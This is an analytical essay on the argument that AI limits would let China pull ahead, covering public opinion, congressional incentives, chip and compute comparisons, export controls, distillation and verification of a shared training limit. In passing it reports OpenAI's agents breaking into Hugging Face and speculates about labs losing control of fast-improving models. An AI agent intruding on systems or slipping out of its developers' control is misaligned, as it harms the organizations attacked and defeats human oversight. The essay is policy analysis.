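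Some people also want the rival to lose. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim ran an experiment with American respondents that varied who gained and lost from trade policies. Those who saw trade as a competition between countries tended to prefer policies that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over policies that helped both. The same preference for relative gains made an equal limit worthless in the games described earlier.

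People may give up a good deal of economic growth to keep a rival from pulling ahead. In 1990 the economist Robert Reich informally asked several groups, including students, executives and State Department officials, to choose between two futures. In one, the American economy would grow by 25 percent over the decade and Japan's by 75 percent. In the other, America's would grow by 8 percent and Japan's by 10.3 percent. By his account, most people in every group except professional economists chose the second, which meant 17 points less growth for America.

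Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, also helps opponents of limits. Most people refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip unless they could win roughly $200. "Giving up the lead" describes a loss from the present position, while "making AI safer" can sound like a gain.

Losses can also make people take risks. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent of participants chose the first. Other participants saw the same programs described by deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die under the second. Of this group, 78 percent chose the gamble. People who think the United States is already behind China may likewise be more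 willing to gamble on fast development.

But losing control of AI or losing a job is also a loss. Loss aversion favors whichever side makes its loss more vivid. This may be why Engagious found that a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, persuaded conservatives when warnings from chief executives had not. None of these psychological experiments tested AI policy, so they suggest why the argument can work but not how often it does.

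### Why officials may be easier to persuade

Officials use the argument far more than one would expect from the polls. ArcaMax reported that Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said at a House hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race" that the country was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both parties agree that AI policy must keep China from dominating the field. Republicans conclude that regulators should hold back, and Democrats reply that well-designed rules help innovation.

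Members of Congress also differ from the public in that most are college-educated men over 50. In Pew's survey, men, older people and college graduates were the most likely to consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important, with at least 50 percent of each group saying so. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

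Legislators also have to think about blame. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. If China releases a better model after Congress passes a limit, opponents can point to the law and everyone who voted for it, but nobody sees a disaster that the limit prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra similarly found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

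After a visible accident, blame shifts toward those who opposed limits. By the fall of 2026, voting against limits had also become risky. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. That figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

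Besides giving the campaign money described earlier, lobbyists can affect what officials believe their voters want. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their estimates of public opinion in their districts with polling data. The staff were often far off, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for advice tended to be further off. The study didn't cover AI, but legislators who hear mostly from technology companies could easily make the same mistake.

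Party cues also matter. Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of a generous or a strict welfare program and told some of them which party supported it. Those students followed their party almost regardless of what the program contained. On AI the cue has worked only partly. Trump opposed a slowdown, but most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Republican legislators have more reason to follow him, because he can support a challenger in their next primary. Following him may not lose them much support from voters, either. In a randomized test, Toscano and Stone found that Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about a candidate who supported limits on state AI laws, though those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly opposed.

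For a treaty, national majorities matter even less, because 34 senators can block one. Research on arms control suggests that a president's reputation affects how hard it is to win senators over. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks described imaginary presidents to Americans in survey experiments. Hawks, who generally favor force, lost less support than doves when they made peace overtures to an enemy, and people trusted their overtures more. An AI agreement with China would therefore probably meet less suspicion if Trump proposed it than if a Democratic president proposed the same terms.

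Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued that dovish presidents must give skeptical senators more in return for approving an arms control treaty, which they called a "ratification premium". Barack Obama, for example, promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval of the New START treaty with Russia. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 to 26, only a few votes above the two thirds he needed.

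## The main replies on AI and how well they hold

Supporters of AI limits can make fewer concessions to skeptical senators if they can show that the competitive-disadvantage argument is wrong. Their main replies attack different premises, and some of these replies weaken each other.

### Safety rules cost very little

The argument assumes that a limit would slow the home side down. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated by how much in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted that there is a race and that America should win it. He was writing in 2025 about bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and his calculation went roughly like this:

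1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A company that pays higher salaries might need $25 million to do the same work.
2. OpenAI's GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested 1 percent in all.
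4. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.
5. America had about ten times as much computing power as China. Dividing 10 by 1.02 leaves an advantage of 9.8.

Alexander thought a tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, the 2 percent shortens America's lead by three to six days.

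One objection is that the real cost could be much higher. Alexander considered the case where his estimate was too low by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Each rule would then add 10 percent, and together they would double the cost of training, cut the advantage to fivefold and use up about 30 percent of the lead in time. Manning (2025), in *AI ARMS RACE 01*, a newsletter from the American Security Project, warned that America "could certainly regulate ourselves out of" dominance in AI. It could, but only with far heavier rules than the ones whose cost Alexander estimated.

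Alexander worried more about rules on using AI, such as a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions about people to check every year for discrimination and to let people appeal. A company that spends billions on training hardly notices such paperwork, but a small business may decide not to use AI at all. China is strongest at putting AI to work in factories and machines, so he thought rules on users could hurt America more than rules on developers. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on developing models and spared those on using them, which is the reverse of what his argument suggests.

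His estimate doesn't cover the proposals of autumn 2026. A speed limit is meant to slow training directly, so it can't be expressed as a 1 percent surcharge. Alexander replied to worries about a pause by noting that most of its supporters want China to pause too, but Amodei's outline of a law doesn't make that a condition.

### America has more chips and more money

Regulation is only one influence on who leads in AI. If China is short of chips, it may fall behind even American companies that follow strict rules. The premise that the rival will slow down less would then be false, although no law had slowed China.

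In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best new chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips will provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

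Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the researchers measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could handle. They found capacity for 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of which seemed to be running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 used as a common unit, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000.

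Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The gap is much smaller in buildings and power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked data centers of all kinds, building by building.

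| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 (Nvidia and Huawei) | 6 million | 1.5 million, each weaker | about 25, by computing power |
| A leading AI data center, in H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 |
| Capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |

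The investment figures exaggerate the difference in capital because the Chinese government pays for more of the work. One high estimate of its spending in 2025 is $56 billion, which would reduce the ratio to about four to one.

China's best hope of closing the gap is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a power buildout that could make up for some of the weakness in chips, since a country with plenty of power can run more chips even if they are inefficient. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a huge data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If Z.ai filled the whole site with chips like those at Horinger, it would have nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would be impressive but still less than half of Colossus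 2's total.

A more serious problem for this reply is that Chinese models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. David Sacks, speaking to Fox Business, estimated the gap in models at only six to nine months. Chips also protect a lead only if companies are allowed to use them. A tenfold advantage in chips easily outweighs a 2 percent cost, but if a law capped the size of training runs, American labs could not use their extra chips to train larger models.

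### America can slow China too

Part of the gap in chips comes from American policy. The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that print the densest circuits. Tightening these controls can compensate for a limit at home, as Amodei proposed.

Alexander thought export controls mattered far more than safety rules. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

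Alexander pointed out that Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race with China while working to loosen chip controls. That doesn't refute what Sacks says about safety rules, but it suggests that some people who make the competitive-disadvantage argument would not accept chip controls as compensation, because they don't want those either.

Restricted chips also get past the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. That is more than Horinger cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws. Smuggling probably can't bring Huawei's own production close to Nvidia's, though. Huawei's chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times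 what China can supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without owning American chips. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account could have looked like an ordinary busy customer.

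Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that the debate over such free-riding sharpened in July 2026, when a Chinese company released the weights of a strong model called Kimi K3. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports both a House bill against distillation and trade sanctions on the labs that practice it. She presents them as ways to buy time for making American models safe, which is what a compensating measure should do. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, adds that American firms sell training data to Chinese labs and that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

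Some people go further and say that American restraint alone would slow China. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a news item that doesn't identify the analysis it describes, compares America to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. It cites Matt Sheehan, who said that Chinese labs rely on distillation because China has only about a tenth of America's computing power.

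A small model shows how far the comparison holds. Let *g* be the American pace and *a* the pace that China could manage without copying. Copying is easier for a country that is further behind, so let each year of gap add *k* to the Chinese pace. The gap stops changing when both countries move at the same speed, which happens when it equals

(*g* − *a*) / *k*

With *g* at 1, *a* at 0.4 and *k* at 0.8, the gap is 0.75 years, or nine months. If American labs slow down by a quarter, *g* falls to 0.75 and the gap settles at 0.44 years of progress at the old pace, a little over five months. China also ends up a quarter slower, because it has less to copy, but America loses about 40% of its lead before that happens. If China could manage three quarters of the old American pace on its own, the lead would eventually disappear.

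So the claim is partly right, and how right depends mostly on *a*, which nobody has measured well. The claim also weakens the case for stopping distillation, because if America blocked all copying, American restraint would no longer slow China.

The claim is most convincing when applied to testing before release. A Chinese lab can't distill a model until somebody sells access to it, so a company that waits 30 days to release a model also makes its imitators wait.

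### The race has no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson dispute the premise that relative position matters greatly. The Moon race ended when somebody landed, but they see no such endpoint in AI. New weapons have always spread to other countries that could build them, and software is easier to copy than hardware. The only lasting victory would be to disable the rival for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who mean this should say so, because few voters would recognize it as winning a race.

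They also argue that the leader's advances speed up its rivals. OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it was built. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Customers also switch easily between models, so being first doesn't secure a market for long.

Arbel and Tokson name two exceptions, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, in which a few countries have kept their lead for decades. They say these leads have lasted because the products require factories, capital and practical know-how, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But training a leading model now also takes a great deal of capital and industrial capacity. Alexander would say that America's lead rests on its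 chips, and he saw no strong evidence that Chinese labs use their chips more efficiently than American labs do. Arbel and Tokson think o1 shifted the contest toward algorithms, where Chinese labs can innovate. If Alexander is right, America's lead is more durable than they think.

The best argument for racing is that a small lead could compound. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one week apart. If their models' capability doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1 percent more capable. If AI takes over its own research and the doubling time falls to a week, the leader's models are always twice as capable. Then even the three to six days in Alexander's estimate might matter.

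Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen. Each tenfold increase in computing power has so far brought a roughly constant improvement, so returns have been diminishing rather than explosive. Limited supplies of chips and electricity would still hold back an AI that could write better software, and the follower would soon begin the same process. These are good reasons for doubt, but they aren't conclusive, because AI already does some of the work of building its successors and nobody knows how short the doubling time could become.

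Even then, the leader would have to do something decisive in the short time before its rival caught up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even a radically advanced AI could neutralize China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network. A rival that feared such an attack might also strike first. If a model's abilities doubled every week, the lab would have almost no time to find out whether it still controlled the model.

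President Trump made a different case for leading, saying in September that winning would help address the risks of AI (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This could be true if the leader used some of its lead for safety, as Amodei wanted, but Trump has mostly objected to doing that.

Arbel and Tokson concede that American superiority has some value, but argue that it belongs in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, as it would for drugs or cars. This is persuasive for most AI rules, but it will not persuade anyone who expects AI progress to compound quickly, as some of the people who run the leading labs do.

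### Unregulated AI endangers its own side

The argument's last premise is that losing ground to the rival would be worse than the harm a limit prevents. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri accepts national security as the goal but says deregulation serves it only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and racing ahead makes the country safer.

His evidence on the first two conditions is mixed. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, but American companies have since regained some ground. Much of the research he cites on innovation concerns environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness, but the effects of AI rules could easily be different.

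He adds most to the condition about safety. In the near term, he expects unregulated AI to help hostile governments with cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long run competing countries might deploy systems they can't control. The first danger has already arrived. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. An American company can therefore give a rival an advantage by building a powerful model and guarding it badly.

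Defenders of racing can answer that American rules cover only American models. If a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a similar model some months later, a terrorist can use that model instead. This is a fair objection to rules against misuse, although a few months may be enough time to fix software or prepare for an attack. The objection is much weaker against rules meant to prevent accidents, since a country that keeps its own labs from losing control of an AI removes one danger whatever other countries do.

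Opponents of limits can also say that Chinese domination would be worse than AI accidents. Vice President Vance has worried about Americans ending up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The democracy activist Jianli Yang argues that AI is not neutral, so it matters whose values are in the code. The fear is reasonable. A dictator needs many people to watch, arrest and fight for him, and some of them may refuse. If AI did that work, his regime might never fall. A country can recover from most disasters, but perhaps not from a regime like that. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

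Whether he is right depends on the limit in question. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of lasting Chinese domination by a tenth of a point. The rule is worth having unless domination is more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. If a long American halt lowered the chance of catastrophe by two points and raised the chance of domination by ten, the catastrophe would have to be more than five times as bad as domination to justify the halt. These numbers are invented, but someone who weighs the risks this way can fear China a great deal and still support testing and audits. Yang himself wants the federal government to regulate AI as well as promote it.

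People who fear an authoritarian lead also assume that the AI would obey its owners. If nobody knows how to control a system, it makes little difference which government built it.

Other defenders of racing rely more on history or resignation. A Hoover Institution essay cites nineteenth-century China, which resisted railroads and factories for fear of social upheaval and within decades was outmatched. That is a good warning against refusing a technology for a generation, but it is little evidence that a month of testing would do similar harm. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that regulation needs a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small. But if Americans can't agree on how to govern AI, it isn't obvious that they would use a victory well.

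### What a shared limit could verify

The last reply is to bind both sides, which works only if each government can check on the other.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical report, deals with training that uses thousands of chips for several months. It sets out six layers of checks meant to work even against a government determined to cheat, without exposing that government's secrets. The aim is to establish which models, data and code a data center used, so that inspectors can run agreed tests on them.

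*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could narrow the search. They would visit data centers, record the number and types of chips, and then keep monitoring the sites. They could ignore most ordinary processors and gaming chips, and sites too small for a large training run. At the remaining sites, the owner would have to show that the chips were not doing forbidden training. Switching the chips off would prove this but would also stop useful services, so inspectors need a way to rule out large training runs while a site keeps answering customers' questions.

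Some of this is possible from a distance. Cottier and Bye found Horinger's buildings, estimated their power and spotted cooling fans running, all without Huawei's help. But their highest plausible figure for Horinger's computing power is about four times their lowest, and photographs of the roofs can't show whether the chips underneath are training a model or running one. Inspectors would need access to the site or the chips to determine that.

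| | How well could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Location and rough power of a large data center | Fairly well, from satellite images |
| Number and types of chips at a declared site | Well, with inspections and continuous monitoring |
| Whether those chips are training a large model | Possibly, with access that no government has yet granted |
| Training spread over many small, hidden sites | Poorly |
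| New algorithms and small experiments | Hardly at all |

How much a hidden site matters depends largely on its size. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, so a treaty could still work if inspectors missed it. But a hundred such clusters could reach the threshold in a month if they worked together without losing speed. They would lose some in practice, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for spreading training over many sites are improving. A treaty may therefore become harder to verify over time.

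Better algorithms cause a similar problem. If a lab learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, a treaty that limits computing power will no longer restrain it as intended. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would have more sites to inspect.

Alexander noted that chips that report their location would help stop smuggling as well as monitor a pause. That makes them unusually attractive to build now, because they would be useful even if China never signed an agreement. Location reporting would not cover the chips Huawei makes for itself unless China agreed to include them.

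Supporters of a shared limit on AI training could write it into law, as Congress tried to do with SALT II's limits on launchers. The law would bind American labs unless the President found that Chinese training exceeded the agreed level. This would not satisfy people who want the United States to stay ahead of China whatever China does.

China also has to want the deal. Salib and his coauthor Simon Goldstein expect it to refuse permanent second place, so they want Washington to threaten to throttle trade unless both countries slow down. Chip controls might work well as such a threat, since China can't yet replace the chips it would lose. But a threat works only if China expects relief when it agrees. If China agreed, Washington would have to ease the controls and let it catch up somewhat. Opponents who had accepted the limit because of those controls would then have reason to object again.
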